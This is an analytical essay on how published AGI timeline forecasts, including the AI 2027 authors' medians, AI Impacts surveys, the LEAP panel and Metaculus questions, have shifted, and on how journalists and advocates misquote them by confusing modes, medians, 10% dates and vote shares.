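In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and that his own were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On November 22 the group explained in a note added to the scenario's foreword that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians had been "somewhat longer".

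AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then introduced a new forecasting model at the end of December. Its median for full coding automation was three to five years later than the April model's. Most of the shift came from changes in how the group modeled the automation of AI research, and less came from new evidence about AI. The model's website showed a run with Lifland's median parameters, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's.

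The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported a delay. According to AI Futures Project, they compared the old modal year with the date from this run and presented the new date as Kokotajlo's, so the two dates differed in both statistic and forecaster. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how confusing the changing dates could be. It correctly described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, then compared this with a new prediction of the 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It reported a delay of about three years, although the scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, seven years before 2034. It also quoted Kokotajlo's November post as an explanation of the December model. Kokotajlo said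 in that post that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 all along, so the article should not have used 2027 as the starting point.

*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Inc., 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article presented an uncertain forecast of a technology as a firm date for human extinction. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

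The authors' medians for AGI moved by much less than seven years:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| Old mode against the new model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

The first two shifts are approximate because the April entries give only a year, which AI Futures Project treats as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's shift could be anywhere from two to three years. Nine months passed between his two forecasts, so his expected wait grew by only about 20 months.

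The 2034 date came from a single run on the website, using Lifland's parameters, and was for superintelligence. His own median in January 2026 for TED-AI, an easier target, was January 2035, which he described as a year and a half earlier than the model's output. If he meant the median of many runs, that median was around mid-2036. Using a single run instead of the median would then change the date by more than two years, even with the same parameters.

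AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, saying it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reporter could have found Kokotajlo's old median in the launch post, but the scenario had 2027 in its title, and the sentence added in November gave no median date. Comparing the new mode with the old one would have been harder. After the articles appeared, the group changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

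Voss (2026) was still repeating the mistake in October 2026, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, for the website Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. The correct medians were 2028 and December 2030, and Kokotajlo had moved his date earlier again by the time Voss wrote.

### The forecasts in 2026

The authors' dates moved earlier in all three of the group's 2026 updates:

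| Forecast | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
| Automated coder, Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo's median | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | | |
| TED-AI, Lifland's median | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | | |
| TED-AI, all authors | | | | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

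Medians don't show most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, and Lifland's was October 2070. Both thought AI might automate coding very soon, and they disagreed mainly about how long it could take if it did not.

In November, Lifland and colleagues switched their headline forecast from the automated coder to the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors expected it in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. If expecting it in 2027 means giving that more than an even chance, his median moved at least a year earlier in under three months.

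Comparing the difficulty of the two milestones gives a minimum for how far Lifland's forecast shifted. Research includes coding, so an automated coder should arrive no later than a superhuman researcher. If he thought in November that the researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027, his median for the coder then must have been at least two years earlier than the January 2030 date he gave in August.

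The main reason for the change was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's parameters had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Their methods still gave different median dates for the superhuman researcher, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

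Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought many people were making updates they should have made months earlier. If he is right, the date of a published revision may be long after the evidence justified it.

Headlines followed the new direction. Defense One ran Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase could describe a 35% chance or a 65% chance, so readers could not tell from it whether 2027 was an early possibility or the forecasters' median.

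The forecasts' assumptions about deliberate slowdowns also changed. In August, AI Futures Project announced that "from now on" its forecasts would assume AI development went as fast as was technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but the authors had not thought much about this, and some had assumed there would be no such slowdowns.

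A forecast that assumes no slowdown can have an earlier headline date than one that allows for it. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development, and gives a 25% chance to a slowdown strict enough to prevent that. Her overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so her median is before 2028 if she assumes no slowdown and in 2028 or later if she doesn't. The effect could be considerable in November, because the authors were calling for an industry-wide pause and so presumably thought one was possible.

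Adjusting the earlier forecasts for the new condition, which excludes a deliberate slowdown, requires knowing what each author had assumed. The condition probably had little effect on the shift between April and August, when the authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter. The August and November forecasts are easier to compare because both exclude a deliberate slowdown. Comparisons with 2025 are less certain, because an author who had allowed for slowdowns then would give an earlier date under the new condition even without expecting faster technical progress.

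Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025. He then moved it later by two and a half years and back again, and in November 2026 the group's forecast for TED-AI implied medians around the start of 2028. Someone comparing only the April 2025 and November 2026 forecasts would miss most of this movement.

### What one person's record can show

A named forecaster can explain which part of the reasoning changed. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder would have to be, which is separate from how fast AI was improving. He had thought it would need to complete coding tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the task length to one year. He also thought that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months. If that pace held, going from one year to three would take about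 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months, so this change alone would bring his date forward by that much.

Lifland's own forecast also differed from the model's result. In April 2025 the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his median was 2030 because he suspected the model contained unknown mistakes. He had therefore already allowed for part of the shift in the model's date when the group later corrected and replaced the model. By August 2026 he thought his original 2030 date looked closer to the truth than the model's original date.

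Individual forecasters' records can also help interpret a crowd's forecast. The median date for Metaculus's stricter AGI question moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and Kokotajlo and Lifland changed direction at about the same time. It would not be surprising if continuing Metaculus forecasters changed their minds in a similar way. Turnover among forecasters may still have contributed to the median's movement, and some people on Metaculus may have followed Kokotajlo and Lifland.

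The two authors' forecasts are also not independent of each other. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. Lifland attributed his move from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Counting the two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate how much the authors agree.

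The predictions in AI 2027 have fixed dates, so they can be checked without relying on the forecasters' current opinions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for changes in computing power and staff. They later raised the estimate to about 75% in an August evaluation that also dropped some old predictions, so the increase combines new evidence with a change in the measure.

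Published histories are also a poor sample of forecasters. The public knows Kokotajlo's record in detail because *AI 2027* attracted attention, which it might not have done if its title had named 2060. People who change their dates a lot have more to write about than people who have given 2070 for a decade. If they publish more often, an average of published histories will overstate how much the typical forecaster has moved. Lifland once made a related adjustment, assuming that people working on AI and AI safety were biased or selected toward short timelines.

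Forecasters who review their own accuracy are an even smaller group. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts he had published in March 2025 and found that progress had been faster than he predicted. He had already argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supported his general view. A forecaster whose errors undermined their view would have less reason to publish them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing forecasters before the outcomes are known, provided that those forecasters keep answering.

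## Which numbers get quoted in news and advocacy

Anyone who quotes an AGI forecast can usually choose from several accurate numbers. The press reports about *AI 2027* and the claim that forecasts fell from fifty years to five contained mistakes, but a writer can also mislead readers by quoting one accurate number and leaving out the rest.

### Choosing among true numbers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers supports at least four dates:

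| What machines could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2037 | 2116 |

A campaigner and a skeptic could accurately quote dates 89 years apart from the same survey of AI researchers. The campaigner could cite the researchers' one-in-ten chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027, and the skeptic could cite 2116, the year when researchers first give machines even odds of being able to do every job.

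Writers face a similar choice with a later survey of 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that a "rapid" scenario would best match AI in 2030 and a 47% chance that a "moderate" one would. Reporting only the 14% makes economists sound dismissive of AI. But in the moderate scenario, AI completes coding jobs that take a person five days and runs semi-autonomous laboratories, so a writer could instead add the two figures and report that economists give a 61% chance of at least that much progress.

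Researchers are also selective when they summarize other people's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues write that the leaders of top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, much sooner than their own panel does. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats this in its announcement of LEAP, its expert panel, but also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI might come in "the next five to 10 years", or 2030–2035. Including his forecast in the range would have made the gap between the leaders and the panel look smaller.

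Writers who cite AI Impacts' survey mostly quote its forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is earlier than its forecast for full automation of labor. Adamczewski sampled 20 works from the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of publications citing the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

If those six had each picked a target at random, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be one in 64. The preference is therefore probably real, although the sample is tiny and consists of academic work, not news. It may come from HLMI's nearer date, which suits the three whose titles mention catastrophic or existential risk. It may also come from the wording, since "every task" sounds more like AGI than "every occupation", or from the amount of data, since AI Impacts collected more than twice as many answers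 about HLMI.

Adamczewski argues for pooling the two results partly because he thinks publishing them separately mostly helps readers choose whichever one fits their preconceptions. Even his own summaries lose information as they get shorter. In the shortest, he writes that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That range covers only the middle 60% of the pooled forecast, and the summary doesn't mention the 40% chance of an earlier or later date.

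### Whether to quote the 10% date or the median

Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI think the median is the wrong date to publicize. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022), Greg Colbourn argued that the headline date should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that people should treat that year as the deadline for making AI safe. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that humanity would be doing far more if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years.

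The argument works like the case for buying insurance. Preparing by a given date is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives by then, *L* is the loss that preparation would prevent if it did, and *C* is the cost of preparing. If the loss is 100 times the cost, a 1% chance is enough to justify preparing. If it is only five times the cost, the chance has to exceed 20%. This is a good reason to look at early dates when the possible loss is very large, but not a reason to choose 10% in particular. The loss also depends on how dangerous AGI would be, and Colbourn wanted surveys to ask for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived in the 10% year.

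Early dates are also hard to establish. Colbourn claimed an increasingly broad consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. His main evidence was that Holden Karnofsky, who had written extensively about AI timelines, estimated a chance of more than 10% within 14 years. A commenter objected that one person's estimate for a longer period was not evidence of a consensus. Colbourn replied that the estimate implied something like 6% or 7% within ten years, and that this would hardly change what he did. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of 10% look arbitrary. Someone working on the 2019 survey of AI researchers later reported that its respondents put the chance at about 8% by 2032.

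The median depends less than the 10% date on how analysts process the answers, as the fitted curves for AI Impacts' survey showed. A small minority can also determine the 10% date in an averaged forecast. If one respondent in ten is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other nine are certain that it won't, the average chance of AGI by 2030 is 10%. Most published series also report medians, which makes the series easier to compare.

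Quoting the median leads people to mistake it for a prediction of when AGI will arrive. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* reports often hearing people who should know better talk as though the median were the whole estimate. *Enough about AI timelines*, another forum post, describes people dropping projects that might not have their full effect until 2029 and looking for faster but worse ones. They think work finished after the median date won't matter. This reasoning is wrong even if the median is correct, because AGI would still have a 50% chance of arriving later.

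The public may also take a 10% date, the date by which a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, as a false alarm if it passes without AGI. If forecasters judge such dates well, nine out of ten will pass this way. Someone who gives AGI a constant 10% chance each year could report a new 10% date every January, always at the end of that year.

A writer with room for two dates should give the 10% date and the median, which together show that the risk may begin soon and that AGI may still take much longer. This fits with the rest of the case for wide forecasts. *Broad Timelines* argues that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years because well-informed people disagree so much.

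### A campaign built on one forecast

In January 2026, Colbourn updated his post as *AI Risk timelines* (2026), which put the 10% date in that year and called for an immediate global pause in AGI development. The date came from a single online dashboard that combined forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi (a real-money prediction market). The dashboard's 80% range for AGI began in 2027, which left roughly a 10% chance of AGI arriving earlier. Colbourn took this to mean 2026. He acknowledged that other forecasts might put the 10% date in 2027, but thought this would make the situation only slightly less urgent.

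A commenter objected that the dashboard's forecasts, which included Metaculus's two AGI questions, were mostly about the wrong event, since a system could pass those tests without being dangerous. Colbourn answered that a single system able to pass them all would be general enough to do AI research too. The commenter disagreed and suggested forecasting automated AI research directly.

The commenter's suggestion is sound, because Colbourn's argument depends on AI that can improve itself, which neither question tests. Following it would not necessarily have given him a much later date. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland put their 10% dates for an automated coder in January and June 2027. An automated coder falls short of an automated researcher, but it is closer to what worried Colbourn than a system that passes Metaculus's tests.

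### The 23% chance that was not a chance

In its first LEAP survey, in mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow progress", "moderate progress" or "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The question, which described all three scenarios, was three and a half pages long. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow".

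Murphy and colleagues released these results on November 10, 2025. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported this as experts giving the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The headline presented the result as a judgment about superintelligence, and the article treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing.

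But the experts had predicted a share of votes, not given a probability. The difference is clearest for a forecaster who expects the panel to be unanimous. Suppose that she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that every panelist will choose "rapid" if it happens and none will if it doesn't. The share will then be either 100% or 0%, so she doesn't expect it to be 23%. Here she is alongside two other invented forecasters:

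| What the forecaster expects | Average share choosing "rapid" | Median share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| A 51% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Exactly 23% of panelists choosing it, for certain | 23% | 23% | 0% |

The first and third forecasters could both answer 23%, although one thinks the panel might well declare progress rapid and the other is sure it won't. The first could also answer 0% if she took the question to mean the most likely share.

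Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) makes the same point using the example of an Icelandic volcano. Someone who thinks the volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 should expect about 100% of volcanologists to say afterward that it did. Someone who thinks the chance is 49% should expect about 0% to say so, and neither answer shows the forecaster's probability.

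The scoring rule partly justifies reading 23% as a probability. According to titotal, a pseudonymous writer who also examined the question, LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so a panelist's best answer is the share they expect on average. If every panelist had worked this out, 23% would be the average expert's probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick "rapid" in 2030. That would be a forecast of a panelist's future opinion rather than of AI itself.

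The share of panelists a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" differs from the probability she gives rapid progress whenever panelists might misjudge what has happened. If one panelist in ten would choose wrongly whether or not progress was rapid, a forecaster who predicts a 23% share gives rapid progress only about a 16% chance. The 23% would overstate her belief because most of the possible errors come from panelists choosing "rapid" when progress has been slower.

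Nobody can apply a correction like this to LEAP's result, because panelists may have answered different questions. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. As titotal points out, Murphy and colleagues also confused three questions. They asked for a share of the vote, described it in a footnote as a probability about how panelists would choose, and reported it in the main text as the probability of rapid progress.

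Bouchard had first objected that the "slow" scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which left no lower option for an expert who expected almost no progress. An author of the report replied that "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to say that the figures concerned the best match among the three scenarios, but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Bouchard raised the difference between shares and probabilities on November 20, and titotal raised it with the Institute. By December 2, the Institute had changed both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose "rapid".

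Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the problem did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the other findings stood, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the announcement had cited this one twice. It was also an obvious number for a journalist to quote.

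The Institute had good reason to ask about votes, because it can count the panel's answers and see who predicted them best, even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal suggested asking panelists two separate questions, one about how likely they think each scenario is and one about how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 AGI question resembles the second, because it asks for the probability that a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists.

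In December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected wording in a blog post about LEAP. But an automatically generated summary below the Institute's corrected announcement still gives the result as a 23% chance.

### Predictions with no definition

Some widely read predictions leave the predicted event undefined. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, published nine predictions for the following year in *AI predictions for 2027*. Most describe something a reader could check, such as a US state passing a law that requires businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition, test or probability.

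The report grades its predictions each year, which most forecasters don't do. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. But it can't grade "AGI 2027" without first deciding what the phrase meant, and by then the outcome will be known. The same problem arose with a 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion, which the report graded a partial hit while adding that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

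"AGI" is even more open to interpretation. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, so by his standard the prediction was out of date when it appeared. A reader who requires machines to be able to do every job could reasonably call it a miss at the end of 2027, whatever AI systems have achieved by then. Such a prediction does not belong in a series of AGI dates, because next year's "AGI 2028" might refer to something else.

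### What a fair citation includes

A fair citation gives the wording of the target, the statistic, the date of the forecast, the group that made it and the previous answer to the same question. For AI Impacts' survey, that takes two sentences:

In October 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. A similar group surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance by 2060.

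A writer discussing jobs should add the 2116 date for every occupation, and one discussing catastrophic risk should add the 10% date of 2027.

Writers can also choose which earlier forecast to compare with the latest one. The latest median for Metaculus's stricter AGI question is later than the February 2025 median but earlier than the February 2026 median. A writer could use the first comparison to say that AGI is getting further away, or the second to say that it is approaching fast. The second is better to quote because Metaculus probably made the question easier between February 2025 and February 2026.

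## Attempts to combine forecasts into one series

A reader who distrusts any single forecast may want an average of many. Adamczewski pooled HLMI and FAOL answers that one survey had collected from one population. Combining forecasts from different surveys, platforms and individuals is harder, because they cover different events, were made at different times and are published as different statistics.

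### Epoch AI's weighted average

In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined ten forecasts of general or transformative AI. Five came from explicit models and five from people's judgment, and the group averaged each kind separately. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts by how far they trusted them. These are the judgment-based ones:

| Forecast | Target | Average weight | Range of staff weights | Median |
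|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Adversarial Turing test | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | List of tests | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | HLMI | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 2059 |

Samotsvety, the smallest group, got the most weight of any group. Its forecast came from eight people, Metaculus's from 314 and AI Impacts' from a survey of 738.

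Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecast and took a weighted geometric mean of the odds. If forecast *i* gives a probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, the combined probability *P* satisfies:

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = Σ *wᵢ* ln[*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)]

The five forecasts gave chances between 40% and 63% for 2050. Combining them with the staff's weights gave 57%. Equal weights would have given 53%, so the staff's preferences made little difference. The combined median was 2045.

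The weights matter far more for the five models, whose medians run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Half the weight went to a model by Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. One staff member gave this model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. With the models' published figures, the first person's weights give about a 68% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the second's give about 33%. The group's combined median for the models, 2089, therefore depends heavily on which staff members chose the weights. Epoch AI warned that its averages were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of averaging.

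The fitted curves also produced probabilities for dates that some forecasters had not addressed. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to only the last two figures, which gives a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI said it expected this curve to miss important parts of Karnofsky's beliefs.

The result is a combined date as of a single moment. To show a trend, the same sources would have to keep forecasting the same targets, and one source changed almost immediately. When Samotsvety published new figures in January 2023, Epoch AI replaced the September 2022 figures in the review with them. With the weights in the table, that replacement alone raises the combined chance of AGI by 2100 from about 82% to 88%. But Samotsvety had also changed its definition of AGI between the two rounds, so some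 of the rise may reflect the new definition rather than a change in belief.

### Dashboards

Public dashboards do something similar automatically with live questions from forecasting platforms. In May 2026, one that combines Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi showed a median of 2031 and an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. Colbourn took his 10% date from a dashboard of this kind. The figures are always current, but they can jump when the set of questions changes.

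The simplest way to combine Metaculus's two AGI questions is to average their medians, but this average can move later when one question closes, even if both medians have moved earlier. In June 2026, the average would have been October 2030. By the latest reading, the median for the weaker question had moved nine months earlier and the median for the stricter one 27 months earlier, so the average would have moved 18 months earlier, to April 2029. If the weaker question had closed between the two readings and dropped out, the average would instead have moved one month later, to November 2030. The weaker question would most likely close because an AI system had passed its tests, so the later date would probably have been a result of AI progress.

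Statisticians who compile price indexes face the same problem when a product is no longer sold. One solution is to measure price changes only for products on sale at both dates and link those changes into a series. A dashboard could likewise average the changes in questions open at both dates, then apply the result to its previous figure. In this example, it would have reported that the forecast date had moved 27 months earlier, which at least reflects a change in an actual forecast.

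Limits on the allowed dates cause a different distortion. Manifold's *AGI When?* market, on a high-quality Turing test, stops at 2049. Users understand that the market will resolve to 2049 if no system has passed by the end of 2048, so they treat that answer as "2049 or later". The limit doesn't affect the median as long as the median is before 2049. But it does affect the mean, which the page uses as its headline year, although the market's description gives its purpose as finding the community's median. One trader noticed that the headline was 2031 when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier.

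A limit like this always makes the mean earlier. If traders put 10% on "2049 or later" and the average date they had in mind was 2080, the mean would be about three years too early. The limit also hides changes in forecasts beyond it, since a trader who moved her forecast from 2090 to 2060 would not change the headline date. In early 2020, such a market could not have shown a median of 2051, which was roughly Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI at the time, so a dashboard built on it would have understated how far forecasts have moved since.

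Another Manifold user said that a large gap between the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts had closed, with both at 2030, but added that the definitions differed. Metaculus's stricter question includes other tests besides the Turing test, so forecasters on the two sites may still disagree despite the matching dates.

### Comparing only the direction

Some analysts track only whether each forecast moved earlier or later, rather than averaging the dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts 15 forecasters, counting Metaculus as one, who have published at least two precise dates with some measure of uncertainty. The dates are for AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, while several others moved later. Everyone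 who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Following the same forecasters removes most of the effect of turnover, though not for Metaculus. The definition is looser than it looks, since the author concedes that applying it to some of the researchers is "a bit of a stretch". The chart also rounds all forecasts to four dates, so a revision made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. At least five of the 15 forecasters (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch) worked on *AI 2027* or its timelines forecast, so if their forecasts move together, the shift is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

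In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues compare how forecasts have shifted across different methods. They note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they argue that this consistency across "independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the robustness of the direction of movement as high and that of specific dates as low.

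Using only the direction of change has the advantage of requiring no conversion between targets. AI Impacts' medians for HLMI and FAOL moved by very different amounts between its last two published surveys, which makes them awkward to average, but both moved earlier. Each series still has to keep its own measure fixed, and some did not. Cotra's median moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022, which Sarma and colleagues attribute to faster progress in algorithms and scaling than the original model assumed. Epoch AI also lists a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI among Cotra's reasons, so part of the shift came from an easier target. Sarma and colleagues also cite a median of around 2033 from a newer Epoch AI model that does not use biology. That earlier date comes from a different method, so it is not a revision of the old forecast.

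Whether forecasts appear to have moved earlier or later can also depend on where the comparison starts. AI Impacts' median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved later between 2016 and 2022, so in early 2023 it would have been evidence against a trend toward earlier dates.

### Whether agreement strengthens the signal

If nothing had really changed and each of five methods was as likely to move earlier as later, all five would move earlier by chance once in 32 times if they were independent, and half the time if four of them copied the fifth.

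Real forecasts fall somewhere in between. Suppose that *n* series have errors of similar size and that the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent series:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five series whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent series, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Adding sources therefore helps very little when errors are this correlated. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are many reasons to think it is well above zero.

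The forecasts being combined, including Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, are not independent. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, Cotra's personal forecast uses her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in Epoch AI's review. Anyone forecasting on Metaculus can read all of these forecasts. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, and warn that corporate forecasts and corporate spending can reinforce each other. Yet they call a European policy assessment "independent", although it reviewed the same evidence and RAND published it too.

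Forecasters' influence on one another matters less if agreement between the series is only meant to show that opinion has shifted. If Metaculus users moved their dates earlier because they had read *AI 2027*, their opinions still changed. Agreement is good evidence of such a shift, especially because the series have different faults. For example, Metaculus edited its questions, while AI Impacts kept its wording but surveyed new people each time. These faults could all bias the forecasts in the same direction if ChatGPT drew people who expect rapid progress to both the platform and the survey, but that would be something of a coincidence.

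The agreement is much weaker evidence that AGI is near. One persuasive but mistaken argument could have moved every group, and so could a chatbot that impressed everyone for the wrong reasons. Sarma and colleagues rate the direction on its consistency and independence, and they separate this from the accuracy of particular dates. The comparison can't by itself support reading "strengthens the signal" to mean that AGI is more likely to arrive soon.

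### Short questions with clear answers

Forecasts about AI over the next year or two have an advantage over forecasts of AGI, because people can check them. About 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media of a group called AI Digest, predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
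|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
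| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were about right on two of the five tests, too slow on two and too fast on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

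Todd reached a less mixed verdict in October 2026, finding that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the average prediction of experts and superforecasters, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

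Both reviews cover FrontierMath, where forecasters' accuracy varied widely. The AI Digest group's median for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, forecasting later and for a date a year further off, predicted only 32% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 94% by September. Whether forecasters underestimated progress therefore depends on the group, even on a single test. Todd's explanation is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the predictions fell between the old trend and the new one.

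Other scorings give different results. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones looked "just right" about six years later. *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast, but its score depends on how the predictions are combined, even when their outcomes are known. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction to get 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

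The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

### Why the scores do not give an AGI date

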